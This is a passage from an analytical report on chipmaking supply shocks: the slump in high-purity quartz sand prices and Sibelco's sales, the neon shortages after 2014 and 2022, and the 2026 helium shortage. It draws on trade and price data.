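| January 2024 | 415,000 | – | – |
| End of April 2024 | 200,000 | – | 22,000 |
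| Mid-May 2024 | 190,000 | – | 16,000 |
| August–September 2024 | 75,000 | – | 9,850 |
| December 2024 | 60,000 | 105,000 | about 8,700 |
| May 2025 | – | 110,000 | – |
| December 2025 | – | 79,000 | – |
| May 2026 | 42,500 | 52,500 | 6,800 |

In August 2024, SMM reported that crucible makers wanted to push prices back to their 2021 level. SMM does not give the 2021 price, but this implies it must have been below 75,000 yuan. The price of Chinese sand fell 90% between January 2024 and May 2026.

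Weak demand caused much of this. By the end of 2024, large crucible makers were running at around 30% of capacity, and some accepted orders only from customers who supplied the sand. But supply was also growing, because high prices had drawn Chinese companies into the business and their production lines began to open in 2024. According to SMM's *In August the scheduled production of PV wafers increased*, most of the new lines made sand for the middle and outer crucible layers, with a small amount for the inner layer.

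A few years earlier, buyers had treated Spruce Pine sand as nearly irreplaceable for the inner layer. The price gap between imported and Chinese sand is a rough measure of how far that has changed. Imported sand cost 75% more than Chinese sand in December 2024, but only about 24% more in May 2026, based on prices in SMM's *Polysilicon Spot Cargo Weakened* (2026).

This is less surprising given the specifications, which set tighter limits for the Chinese sand than for the imported sand on every listed impurity except lithium. SMM's *Imported High-purity Quartz Sand* (2024) lists up to 14 ppm of aluminium, 0.7 ppm of potassium and 0.5 ppm of lithium. For sand from Pacific Quartz and two other Chinese producers, SMM's *China High-Purity Quartz Sand* (2026) lists up to 12 ppm of aluminium, 0.2 ppm of potassium and 0.9 ppm of lithium. These are solar grades, and Chinese sand still falls short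 for chip crucibles, where traces of lithium matter more.

Quartz prices rose sharply after 2021, and the glut was plain by mid-2024, so new supply took roughly two years to arrive. That is encouraging for anyone worried about a lasting surge in demand for ordinary crucible sand, but it is weaker evidence about chip-grade quartz.

The slump has cast doubt on Sibelco's own expansion. Robert Goodin of the US Geological Survey reported that both Spruce Pine companies were still expanding in 2025, when Sibelco's first project was due to finish. Sibelco's announcements of its results for 2025 and the first half of 2026 mention neither the completion of that project nor a decision to build the second, but they do stress tight control of capital spending. The case for the second expansion rested on long-term contracts with solar companies, and in May 2025 Chinese crucible makers were planning to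 renegotiate their contracts for imported sand at lower prices, according to SMM's *Domestic Crucible Firms Plan to Renegotiate Long-Term Contracts* (2025). Sibelco is therefore unlikely to be spending $500 million on the original schedule of 2024 to 2027.

### What cut Sibelco's quartz sales

Sibelco's quartz business did badly in 2025. The company said it was still recovering from Helene and that the tariff dispute between the United States and China had disrupted its exports. In 2026 it put more emphasis on a third cause, the solar slump. Sibelco does not report quartz sales separately in these announcements, so outsiders can't calculate how much each cause contributed, although the timing helps to separate them.

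Sibelco (2025) reported that group earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) fell by 15.9% to 233 million euros in the first half of 2025. Revenue rose by 7%, but this included revenue from a glass recycling company that Sibelco had bought in June 2024. For the full year, Sibelco (2026) reported flat revenue and a 3% fall in EBITDA, with Europe and the recycling business making up for weak quartz sales.

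Sibelco's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 4% lower than a year earlier, excluding acquisitions and currency changes. The company said this was mostly because the solar quartz market had been strong in the first quarter of 2025. That quarter began less than three months after the restart, so it should have been among the worst if storm damage had been holding back sales. Some of the demand may have come from customers restocking after the storm or buying early because they expected tariffs, but Sibelco had quartz to sell them.

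The water reports support this. Sibelco North America's *2025 Annual Water Use Report* for Schoolhouse and its report for Crystal together show average water use only 5% below that of the nine months to September 2024. If the plants ran at close to their old rate while sales fell, unsold quartz should have accumulated. Sibelco did report in mid-2025 that more of its cash was tied up in working capital, which includes stock, but that figure covers the whole group.

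The hurricane probably explains the lost sales of late 2024 and some repair costs, but little of the weakness after March 2025. Tariffs are a much better explanation for the next few months. The United States and China raised their tariffs on each other's goods above 100% in April 2025 and cut them in mid-May, and Sibelco reported disrupted exports to China in its half-year statement.

Tariffs cannot explain why prices kept falling after the worst of the dispute had passed. The price of imported sand fell by more than half between May 2025 and May 2026. By then SMM was reporting rising stocks of sand, and an unnamed producer outside China had postponed its production plans. Sibelco's half-year announcement for 2026 describes solar quartz as a difficult market and does not mention the hurricane or tariffs on quartz.

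The Quartz Corp's activity seems to have followed a similar path but fallen more sharply. Its *2025 Annual Water Use Report* for Grassy Creek implies that the plant used about a third less water per month than in the first half of 2024. January 2025 was its busiest month in either year, so storm damage is again an unlikely explanation for the later decline.

### Quartz as a means of pressure

Because China makes most of the world's solar wafers and Spruce Pine has most of the best quartz, the US government could in principle threaten to cut off China's supply. A short disruption caused by tariffs in the spring of 2025 was a partial test of this. The price of imported sand in China rose from 105,000 yuan in December 2024 to 115,000 in May 2025, then fell to 110,000, according to SMM's *Slight Price Reduction in Imported High-Purity Quartz Sand, More Declines Expected* (2025).

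A rise of 10% is small compared with a tariff of over 100%. Buyers may have used existing stock or obtained exemptions, and sand that The Quartz Corp refined in Norway may not have counted as American. Buyers could also turn to Chinese sand. SMM reported at the end of April that the shift towards Chinese sand had weakened slightly as the effect of the trade war faded, and that crucible makers had resisted an earlier price rise. The dispute visibly hurt Sibelco, while Chinese solar companies were still worried about a surplus of wafers.

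The small price gap of May 2026 suggests that the threat has weakened further, at least for solar. Imported sand then cost 10,000 yuan a tonne more than Chinese sand, or 10 yuan a kilogram. If a crucible contains 20 kg of inner-layer sand, its maker paid about 200 yuan extra for American sand, or 3% of the crucible's price. A full export ban would cost makers more than that, because Chinese sand would also become more expensive without its main competitor. But since buyers are paying so little extra for American sand, they can probably do without it.

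China has no domestic sand of the grade needed for chip crucibles, so an export ban could do real harm once stocks ran down. It would also push Chinese wafer makers to develop a local supplier. A few years of scarcity during the solar boom already led to a lot of new Chinese capacity, so the threat of a ban might be effective only once.

For now, the US is relying on subsidies. On 20 October 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told a rally in North Carolina that Sibelco would build "quartz manufacturing" there, an investment worth "hundreds of millions of dollars", as Collins (2026) reported in *Lutnick announces investment to boost semiconductor production in North Carolina*. Two days later, the Commerce Department announced a letter of intent under which Sibelco North America would receive up to $56 million for research and development and the government would take a minority stake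 without voting rights, according to CNA's *US to award $389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors*. Lutnick's larger figure may have included Sibelco's own spending, but he gave no breakdown.

The money comes from the research programme of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. It is meant to improve the purification and finishing of ultra-high-purity quartz for crucibles and other chip equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips*. Sibelco plans to develop new leaching methods, which dissolve impurities out of the sand, and to build a demonstration facility for testing new products.

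This makes commercial sense for Sibelco, since Chinese competitors have eroded much of the price premium on solar sand but have not yet reached chip grade. Chipmakers could also benefit if better leaching turned more of the rock into sand fit for their crucibles. But the demonstration facility will also be in North Carolina, and the award does not pay for a stockpile or a second source of ore, so the new equipment would have nothing to purify if a storm shut the Spruce Pine mines for a year.

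## What happened to neon after 2014 and 2022

Neon became several times more expensive after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and its price rose about fiftyfold in the first half of 2022. No chipmaker appears to have reported losing production for lack of neon on either occasion. The first shortage left chipmakers with larger stocks, more suppliers in China and lasers that used less gas, all of which helped them in the second.

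### The Soviet inheritance

The Soviet Union fitted the oxygen plants at its steelworks with equipment to collect neon, krypton and xenon. Hitomi Fukuda of the laser maker Gigaphoton links this partly to Soviet work on high-powered laser weapons. From 1990 to 2012, many of these plants vented their crude neon because nobody would buy it. Meanwhile, Ukrainian firms learned to purify neon to laser grade, and cheap crude gas from the steelworks gave them an advantage few rivals could match.

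The surplus was shrinking before any fighting began because steelmakers were closing old oxygen plants or replacing them with units that could not collect neon. Fukuda estimates that the world lost about 125 million litres of annual neon production between 2012 and 2014, so the conflict only partly caused the shortage that followed.

### The first shock

The neon shortage began in July 2014, according to gasworld's *The Rare Gases Roller-Coaster Fueled by Volatile Markets*. Its author had followed the market for almost 40 years and had never seen neon run short before. The shortage became acute in May 2015. Cacouris and Rausa write in *How One Light Source Manufacturer Overcame The 2015 Neon Crisis* that chipmakers faced supply cuts of at least 15%. Gas suppliers in Japan expected to run out by the end of August, which would have shut down the country's chip production.

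Estimates of the rise in neon prices range from 60% to a hundredfold. The lowest, from SPIE, looks like a misprint for the 600% that DeCarlo and Goodman report. Electronics360's *Neon Gas Skyrockets* (2015) reports that the price of a 6,000-litre bottle rose from about $1,000 in 2014 to $6,000 in September 2015. The JRC cites a twentyfold rise in the annual price between 2013 and 2015. The hundredfold figure, from gasworld's *Another volatile year for rare gases* (2016), probably reflects what desperate buyers paid for small amounts, since most neon is sold under long-term contracts.

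Ukraine's customs data show a smaller and later rise. The average value of its rare gas exports was $51 per cubic metre in 2014, slightly less than in 2013, and $174 in 2015. It fell to $98 in 2016 and $67 in 2017. These averages include krypton and xenon, so they are only a rough guide to neon, but they suggest most of the rise came at least nine months after Russia annexed Crimea.

*A PE Model of Neon Exports from Ukraine* (DeCarlo, Goodman and Riker, 2022) gives the export volumes behind these values. They fell 35%, from 251,324 cubic metres in 2014 to 162,116 in 2015. If Ukraine had 70% of the world market, the world lost about a quarter of its supply.

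### How the first shortage ended

Cymer, where Cacouris and Rausa worked, had about 2,500 lasers in more than 150 fabs. Within several weeks, it gave customers temporary settings that cut gas use by about 30% but made the lasers less efficient. It then rewrote the software that controls when a laser takes in fresh gas.

Such a change normally needs six to nine months of testing on a few lasers. Cymer instead tested the software on more than 40 lasers in a dozen fabs and had results by July. In early September it offered all chipmakers an update that halved gas use. In December, according to Laser Focus World's *Cymer second-generation lithography lasers reduce neon consumption* (2015), it announced a second version that it expected to save up to 75% on argon-fluoride lasers. Suppliers can therefore shorten testing, at least when every customer has the same problem and is willing to lend its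 machines.

Chipmakers had lost 15% to 25% of their neon supply, and Cymer's temporary settings cut neon use by 30%, so any fab that used those settings could probably have kept running indefinitely.

The Japanese forecast also suggests that gas reserves were small. Running out between May and the end of August puts *T*, the time until shortage, at about 3.5 months. With 15% to 25% of supply gone and no cut in consumption, that implies less than one month of stock. Japan may have lost a larger share of its supply than other countries, in which case its stocks were larger than this estimate.

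Fukuda puts world neon production in 2015 at 400 million litres, about 75 million short of demand. According to gasworld, new plants, mostly in China, then added about 20% to supply, while laser software cut demand by about 20%. Applied to Fukuda's figures, these changes would have raised supply to 480 million litres and cut demand to 380 million, leaving a surplus of 100 million. Either change alone would have closed the gap. By the end of 2016, neon cost no more than before the shortage.

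Few people had expected this. *Trouble brews for chip makers as neon shortage looms* (2016) warned that neon would run short from 2017, partly because EUV machines were late. Fukuda thought the problem would last several years. Her warning that saving neon could lead investors to cancel new plants was better founded. Jones writes that the panic faded and Ukraine's low costs again made it the leading supplier. Its market share had fallen, but chipmakers still depended heavily on two firms in a country at risk of invasion.

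### The second shock

Neon was getting scarce before February 2022. In September 2021 China closed steel mills to reduce pollution before the Winter Olympics and to cut demand for Australian iron ore. DeCarlo and Goodman report that this tripled neon prices into early 2022. In January 2022 South Korea was paying twice the previous year's average for neon imports, according to Asia Economy's *Global Supply Chain Shaken by Ukraine Crisis* (2022).

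Cryoin stopped work on 24 February, the day Russia invaded, and Ingas had stopped by 11 March. ArNOX, a smaller purifier in Kyiv, announced that it could not fulfil its contracts. The JRC cites statements that its plant had stopped after being bombed. When Ukraine gave up Mariupol in May, it also lost the Azovstal steelworks, a major source of crude neon.

In June, Russia began requiring special government approval to export neon and other rare gases, initially until the end of the year, the Korean trade newspaper ETNews reported. Russia later extended the rule through 2023. SiliconExpert's *Russia Bans Export of Neon Gas* (2022) called the rule a ban and put Russia's share of the world's neon at 30%.

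Korean trade data suggest that the rule worked more like a licence. South Korea's rare gas imports from Russia rose by $68.3 million in 2022, to $84.8 million, according to OEC. Higher prices explain some of this, and the category includes gases other than neon. But in February 2023, with the rule still in force, all of South Korea's neon imports came from Russia. The source is *Semiconductor “cold wave” and the impact of localization in South Korea*, an article on a Chinese gas vendor's website.

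The table gives prices in dollars per kilogram. The Chinese prices are converted from yuan per cubic metre and are for industrial grades, which are less pure than laser gas.

| Date | South Korean import price | Chinese wholesale price |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 average | 59 | – |
| October 2021 | – | about 75 |
| January 2022 | 122 | – |
| Late February 2022 | – | about 300 |
| March 2022 | – | about 3,000 |
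| January–March 2022 average | 350 (from China) | – |
| April 2022 | 1,460 (from China) | – |
| May 2022 | 2,480 (from China) | – |
| June 2022 | 2,900 (from China) | – |
| February 2023 | 54 | – |

The March figure comes from Che's *War in Ukraine inflates price of neon for chip-making*, which reports that the Chinese price rose almost ninefold in three weeks. South Korean importers were paying about the same price by June, so the increase took roughly three months to reach them. It took even longer to reach chipmakers. An official at a gas supplier told ETNews that the company was still charging its first-quarter price.

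Neon prices rose more in 2022 than people who had studied the first shock expected. In July 2022, DeCarlo and colleagues forecast that neon would cost 84% to 195% more that year than in 2021, reasoning that buyers' diversification since 2015 would limit the increase. But South Korean importers had already paid about six times the 2021 average price for Chinese neon in the first quarter.

The import price then fell almost as steeply as it had risen. By February 2023 it was 98% below its peak and lower than the 2021 average. It did not stay that low, and the average for 2023 was probably about $163, nearly three times the 2021 level.

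### What became of the plants

The Ingas plant is almost certainly lost. A promotional article from Interfax-Ukraine says the siege of Mariupol completely destroyed it. The company seems to have survived, since it still advertises its gases in gasworld. PolicyRisk's *Ingas Mariupol Plant* reports that its managers moved to territory under Ukrainian control and restarted some production at an undisclosed site. No output figure seems to be available for that site, so it would be unwise to count on its supply.

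Cryoin's plant survived, but its owners lost control of it. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, accused the management of an Odessa gas company of selling purified gas and equipment to Russia through an affiliate in the Middle East. The SSU did not name the company, but said its real owners were Russian citizens who had formally sold it to a Cypriot firm in 2022. OSINT for Ukraine's *Shrouded in Neon* makes similar claims about Cryoin, and says the company and its Russian partner moved production to Romania after Ukraine prosecuted them.

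A Kyiv court transferred Cryoin's shares and property to Ukraine's Asset Recovery and Management Agency (ARMA). In September 2025 the agency began looking for a manager and said the plant could resume work without further investment (ARMA, 2025). It opened a formal tender in November, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *ARMA is looking for a receiver for the arrested neon producer Cryoin*. The plant's production buildings cover only about 1,000 square metres, but before the war it supplied perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the neon chipmakers used.

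Articles promoting Cryoin continued to appear in early 2026, some of them about its South Korean joint venture. *Ukrainian neon gas maker shifts production to South Korea* reports that the Korean company JI Tech owns 51% of the venture. It is unclear how much neon the venture makes or who now controls Cryoin's share.

Ukraine's supply did not fall quite to zero. The Kametstal steelworks sold 16,000 cubic metres of crude neon-helium mixture within Ukraine in 2022, up from 6,500 the year before, according to GMK Center's *Kametstal has shipped 16,000 cubic meters of neon-helium mixture*. The buyers may have purified it. Even if the mixture had been pure neon, it would have equalled only 8% of Ukraine's rare gas exports in 2021.

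### How long stocks could have lasted

ETNews reported that South Korean chipmakers usually held more than three months of neon. Techcet estimated that the largest chipmakers held two months or more. The table applies the formula to several groups of buyers, counting from 24 February 2022. The first two rows assume that chipmakers everywhere held as much as the South Koreans. For Ukraine's share of US supply, the two US rows use Techcet's claim of 90% and the upper limit of 44% implied by Linde's figures.

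| Buyers | Stock, *C* (months) | Share lost, *s* | Share replaced, *m* | Months until shortage, *T* | Shortage begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chipmakers, Ukraine lost | 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 6 | Late August 2022 |
| All chipmakers, Russia lost too | 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 3.75 | Mid-June 2022 |
| US fabs, highest estimate | 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 2.2 | Early May 2022 |
| US fabs, Linde's figures | 2 | 0.44 | 0 | 4.5 | July 2022 |
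| South Korea, no new supply | 3 | 0.28 | 0 | 10.7 | January 2023 |
| South Korea, with domestic neon | 3 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 25 | March 2024 |

The dates in 2022 passed without a known loss of chip production, so users must have replaced some of the missing gas or lost less than these estimates assume. If half of all supply was gone, a three-month stock would have lasted until the end of 2022 as long as users replaced 20% of their normal use, which is believable. A US fab that had lost 90% of its supply and held two months of stock would have had to replace 70% of its normal use, which is much harder to believe. This is another reason to doubt that US fabs depended on Ukraine for 90% of their neon.

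Interfax-Ukraine says the industry felt "a real shortage" but does not name a fab that cut production. SPIE reported that Intel and the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials warned that specialty gas supplies would stay tight well into 2023. A large listed company could hardly have hidden a serious stoppage from investors. Small fabs might have lost some output unnoticed, and by late 2022 many chipmakers had few orders and would have had little reason to mention neon.

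### What kept the fabs supplied

Companies got through the first few months mainly by using their stocks. A South Korean industry official said that companies usually stocked rare gases three months ahead and bought them at fixed prices, so there was no big shock until the middle of 2022. The stocks were probably larger because of the first shortage. DeCarlo and Goodman note that some firms had started stockpiling neon to reduce their risk.

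After that, Chinese neon mattered most. In May 2022 South Korea imported a record 17.1 tonnes from China. Judging by the JRC's figures, South Korea normally used about 9.6 tonnes a month and bought 60% of its imports from China, so the May imports were about three times the usual monthly amount. The extra 11 tonnes or so equalled a quarter of what the world's chipmakers used in a month.

South Korean buyers were also adding to their stocks when prices were at their peak. They spent about $42 million on Chinese neon that month and bought enough for nearly two months of normal use.

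China also supplied the United States. IndexBox's *China* lists 2022 exports of 115,500 cubic metres of rare gases to the United States and 149,700 to South Korea. An unknown share was neon. OEC values the sales to South Korea at $447 million, or about $3,000 per cubic metre. Neon cost less than that even at its peak, so those sales must have included a lot of krypton or xenon, which are more expensive.

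Some of the extra Chinese neon probably came from steel mills that reopened after the Olympics, just as Ukraine's plants stopped, and some from stocks. Plants that companies began building after the invasion can hardly have contributed, because new capacity takes at least a year. Much of the Chinese capacity was built after the 2014 shortage, so that shortage helped end the next one.

South Korea's own neon production helped a little. The steelmaker POSCO opened its first neon plant in January 2022 after two years of development, according to Hwang's *POSCO Achieves Domestic Production of Rare Semiconductor Gas 'Neon'*, so the project began before the war. The plant could meet 16% of South Korean demand, or about 3% of what chipmakers used worldwide. SK hynix reported using domestic gas for about 40% of its neon in 2022.

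Taiwan deserves less credit because the chipmaker TSMC and others were still planning local production. SPIE's mention of the discovery of a "neon-rich area" off Brazil seems to be a misunderstanding, because Neon is the name of an oil field there.

Recycling did little in 2022, since Samsung and SK hynix did not start using recycled neon until 2024 at the earliest. Software had already reduced the amount of neon chipmakers needed. If the savings of 2015 and 2016 cut demand by 20%, chipmakers would have needed 25% more gas in 2022 without them, and their stocks would have run out sooner.

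Weak demand for chips explains the fall in neon prices better than it explains how fabs kept running through the spring and summer of 2022. The JRC reports that shipments of silicon wafers reached a record in the first quarter of 2022. They kept rising until the third quarter, then fell by about 13% by the first quarter of 2023. Fabs were therefore processing as much silicon as ever when neon was most expensive.

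The slump makes South Korea's later independence from imports look greater than it was. In February 2023 the country imported only 2.4 tonnes of neon, the least in more than eight years and 75% below its normal monthly use. Domestic production could account for 16 percentage points of that drop. Even if chip production had fallen by a fifth, that would explain only another 20 points. The remaining 39 points, about half the drop, probably came from companies using up gas they had bought in 2022. Imports for all of 2023 seem to have been about 103 tonnes, or nearly nine tonnes a month, so most of the drop was temporary.

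Fabs therefore kept running mainly because of stocks and existing Chinese capacity. Demand then weakened before it became clear whether this supply could last. If chip production had kept growing through 2023, prices would probably have stayed high for longer, and fabs without long-term contracts might have had to compete for gas.

### Dependence on China

By 2026, chipmakers had more sources of neon than in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware. But much of their dependence had moved from Ukraine to China, which is probably now the largest producer.

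South Korea's new plant at Gwangyang shows how hard it is to avoid Chinese suppliers. POSCO agreed in December 2023 to build it with China's Zhongtai Cryogenic Technology, KED Global reported, and completed it in 2026. Zhongtai supplies some of the crude gas and won a $24.6 million contract for the purification equipment, according to Tang. Construction took more than two years, far longer than a fab with three months of stock could wait in a crisis.

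Losing Chinese neon would have hurt South Korea more in 2022 than losing Ukrainian and Russian neon did. With three months of stock and no replacement supply, its fabs would have run short five months after losing the 60% of their neon that came from China, compared with nearly eleven months after losing Ukrainian and Russian neon. The new domestic plants have probably lengthened that five months, but by how much depends on how much neon they make without Chinese crude gas.

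China's neon comes from many steelworks and purifiers, so a siege or an accident could not stop it all at once. But the Chinese government could restrict exports, as it did with the chip materials gallium and germanium in 2023. It could also cause a shortage unintentionally. The steel mill closures of 2021 tripled neon prices, though they were ordered for reasons unrelated to chips.

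## What the 2026 helium shortage adds

A fall in chip orders eased the neon shortage within a year, and the hurricane hit a quartz market that already had a glut. Neither event showed how chipmakers would cope with losing an input with few suppliers while running at full capacity. The 2026 helium shortage is a much closer test. From March, war in the Gulf cut off about a third of the world's helium supply. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that customers wanted more chips than the company could supply (Lisa Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

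### What helium does in a fab

Several steps in chipmaking heat the wafer in a near-vacuum, which has too little air to carry the heat away. The wafer lies on a cooled plate, but the two touch only at scattered points, so the machine feeds a little helium into the gap to carry heat across. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and does not react with the wafer. Hydrogen conducts slightly better, but it is flammable and reacts with many materials.

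The Tom's Hardware article *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* lists two other main uses for helium. Technicians use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers because its tiny atoms slip through defects that stop other gases. Helium also carries reactive chemicals into the chamber when a machine deposits a thin film. Argon or nitrogen could probably replace it as the carrier gas in some recipes, after testing. Helium is much harder to replace in cooling and leak detection.

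The physicist Moses Chan suggested neon as a possible coolant in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), but said it might cost 10,000 times as much as helium. That figure looks far too high, since South Korea paid about $137 per cubic metre for neon in 2023, while helium in China cost 70 to 95 yuan ($10 to $14) in late November 2026, according to 中金在线's *氦气* (2026). The real obstacle is quantity, because chipmakers use a fifth of the world's helium, according to an industry estimate in CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. That is about 38 million cubic metres a year, roughly 60 times the volume of neon they use.

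Newer chips also need more helium. Danish Faruqui of the consultancy Fab Economics estimates in Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain* that a wafer took 8 to 10 litres at the 45-nanometre generation and takes about 240 at 2 nanometres. Faruqui describes these as litres of liquid, which cannot be right, but the figures are plausible as litres of gas. If a wafer took 240 litres of liquid, it would use about 180 cubic metres of gas. At that rate, the whole industry's helium would be enough for only about 210,000 wafers a year, and the world uses more than 100 million.

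### How the supply broke

Most helium comes from natural gas plants, which separate it as a by-product. The table lists the main producers, with 2025 figures from Business Today.

| Producer | Output (million cubic metres) | Share of world | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81 | 43% | Exports rose |
| Qatar | 63 | 33% | Almost all supply stopped in March |
| Russia | 18 | 9% | Export restrictions from April |
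| Algeria | 11 | 6% | – |
| Canada | 6 | 3% | – |
| Others | about 11 | 6% | – |

QatarEnergy, the state gas company, stopped production at its Ras Laffan complex on 2 March after Iranian drone strikes. It then declared force majeure, which frees a supplier from its contracts when events make delivery impossible. Later in March, missiles damaged two of Qatar's 14 units for liquefying natural gas. The two units account for 17% of the country's liquefaction capacity and should return to service in the second half of 2029, according to Arab News' *Qatar to begin LNG production from North Field East expansion*.

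The damage explains only a small part of the helium shortage. QatarEnergy put the lasting cut in its helium exports at 14%, or about 9 million cubic metres a year, which is less than 5% of world supply. Most of the rest of the shortage arose because ships could not safely pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Without tankers to take away the liquefied natural gas, the undamaged units could not run normally or produce much helium.

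Helium could therefore return much faster than the repair dates suggest. Qatar's energy minister, Saad al-Kaabi, said in September that normal gas operations could resume within weeks of the strait reopening (Asian Oil and Gas' *QatarEnergy's LNG Expansion Faces Delays from Hormuz Crisis*, 2026). On 5 December he said Qatar was again sending liquefied gas through the strait, but only in limited quantities (BOL News' *Qatar Energy Minister*).

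China banned helium exports on 10 July. A week later its commerce ministry said China was a major importer and wanted to protect domestic supply, according to Xinhua's *China to adjust export controls on helium based on supply-demand changes* (2026). Analysts cited in cash.ch's *Exportkontrollen auf Helium* say China imports more than 85% of its helium, half of it from Qatar, which makes the ministry's explanation believable. The ban probably removed little helium from the world market, but it kept Chinese traders from selling scarce gas abroad at a profit.

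### How chipmakers replaced Qatar's helium

South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier, Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, though that figure includes gases other than helium. Still, Taiwan was becoming more dependent on one country while chipmakers were looking for new sources of neon.

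If fabs in Taiwan and South Korea had started with 45 days of helium, then with no replacement, Taiwan's would have run short in late April and South Korea's in mid-May. To last until the end of September, Taiwan would have had to replace or save about 67% of its normal use, and South Korea about 43%.

Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan seem to have coped with the shortage by turning to US helium. In *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026), Sherri Wang found from customs data that the United States had become the main supplier of helium and other noble gases to all three. At the end of July, Wang wrote in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026) that the countries' chipmakers had so far avoided broad disruption to production.

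American producers cannot have filled the whole gap. CBS News reported in October that US helium exports had risen 70% since the war began, but did not say whether this was by volume or value. Higher prices could explain much of a rise in value. If the United States had been exporting half its output, a 70% rise in volume would add about 28 million cubic metres a year, less than half of what Qatar used to produce. Suppliers also drew on helium stored in salt caverns, and some customers had to use less.

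Early in the crisis, the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth expected medical scanners and rockets to get all the helium they needed and chipmakers to get about 95%, according to Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*. If a third of world supply disappears and chipmakers still get 95%, everyone else gets about 60% of what they normally use. A University of Chicago laboratory was offered 50% of what it had used the year before.

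Chipmakers faced some rationing. Polar Semiconductor, which makes chips for cars and other products in Minnesota, buys helium from three suppliers, and one of them limited its deliveries. Recycling probably made little difference across the industry, since even Samsung recycled helium on only one production line in 2025.

### Whether chip output fell

TSMC's results show no sign of a fall. Its sales for July to September reached a record $46.7 billion, 16% more than in the previous quarter and 41% more than a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. The company had predicted at most $45.8 billion.

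Higher prices could have raised TSMC's sales even if its output fell. Its expensive new 2-nanometre chips rose from 3% to 8% of sales, but sales of everything else still grew by about 10% in three months. Output of those older chips could have fallen only if their average revenue per wafer rose by more than 10% that quarter. That is possible, since customers may have moved to more expensive types, but higher output is the simpler explanation.

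No major product group at TSMC seems to have run short of helium. Sales of chips for high-performance computing, which include AI chips, grew 22% from the previous quarter, smartphone chips 10% and car chips 23%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*. If TSMC had been diverting scarce helium to AI chips, car chip sales should not have grown just as fast.

The evidence for memory chips is weaker. The Standard's *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast* reports that Samsung forecast a nearly ninefold rise in quarterly profit, to more than 100 trillion won. But AI demand had already made memory scarce, and scarcity raises profits even when a company makes fewer chips. Samsung could have lost a few per cent of its output to helium rationing and still forecast that profit. SK hynix said early in the war that there was "almost no chance" of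 any effect on the company, but that was a forecast.

The clearest report of harm came in March from a sales executive at VAT, a Swiss maker of components for chip machinery. The executive said tight helium supply was already affecting production at VAT and other companies, according to Newsmax's *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026). But in November Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace she had not heard of any company closing a plant.

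By October, demand for AI chips was still far above what TSMC could supply (Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026)). TSMC's output was therefore almost certainly limited by its number of fabs and machines, even with a third of the world's helium gone. This is better evidence than either earlier shock provides, because a fab running at full capacity has no idle machines to make up lost wafers later. However, it doesn't show how a shortage would affect a rapid buildout in which sales multiplied, since TSMC expected its sales to grow by about 44% in 2026.

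### Storing helium, neon and quartz

Helium is the hardest of the three materials to stockpile. Suppliers ship it as a liquid at about −269 °C, and heat leaking into the container slowly boils it off. The head of one helium company told Zawya that a supplier has about 45 days to deliver it to the user. Neon keeps indefinitely as a gas in a sealed cylinder, and quartz sand keeps as long as it stays clean and dry.

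Chipmakers could store both helium and neon as compressed gas, but neon is a much better candidate for a stockpile at the fab. At about 7.5 cubic metres per cylinder, a six-month supply for the world's fabs would fill about 2.5 million cylinders of helium but only about 43,000 of neon. The neon itself would cost only $44 million at South Korea's 2023 import price.

Salt caverns can store helium in bulk, but only where the geology allows, and usually far from the fabs. The United States government sold its federal helium reserve in 2024. The Japanese supplier Iwatani holds stocks in Japan and the United States, which partly explains how it kept deliveries stable in March.

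### Starting production somewhere else

Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay, and collects in some natural gas fields. Helium producers need one of these fields, whereas neon producers can extract neon from air anywhere. But several countries have suitable fields, so helium is still easier to find elsewhere than quartz for chip crucibles.

On 4 December Oman LNG proposed a plant that would make 1,000 tonnes of helium a year (MEED's *Oman LNG announces helium project* (2026)). That is nearly 6 million cubic metres, or about 9% of Qatar's output in 2025.

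Startups in the United States are looking for helium too, but Kornbluth says in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that they struggle to raise money because they have no revenue yet. Kornbluth also expects the shortage to end almost at once if the strait opens, which must make lenders more cautious. Investors in neon faced the same problem in 2022.

### Who gives way when supply is short

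Helium spot prices had about tripled by October, according to a former Air Liquide executive quoted by CBS News. Neon prices rose about fiftyfold in 2022. Helium probably rose less partly because four fifths of it goes to users outside chipmaking, and some of them, such as sellers of party balloons, can easily stop buying. If all users outside chipmaking gave up their share, chipmakers could keep running after losing up to 80% of world supply. For neon, the limit is only about 30%, because chipmakers use most of it.

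Chipmakers can also afford high helium prices. In past shortages helium has sold for more than $2,000 per thousand cubic feet, or about $70 per cubic metre. At that price, the helium for a 2-nanometre wafer would cost about $17, while the wafer sells for well over $10,000. University laboratories and welding shops cannot match what chipmakers can pay. Among chipmakers, those with the cheapest products and the least buying power would probably be outbid first, though Polar's experience is only weak evidence for this.

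Solar manufacturers are the quartz users most likely to give up Spruce Pine sand, because they can now switch to Chinese sand. That would free Spruce Pine sand for chip crucibles if demand surged. It would help much less if the mines closed, because chipmakers could then bid only for sand already in stock.

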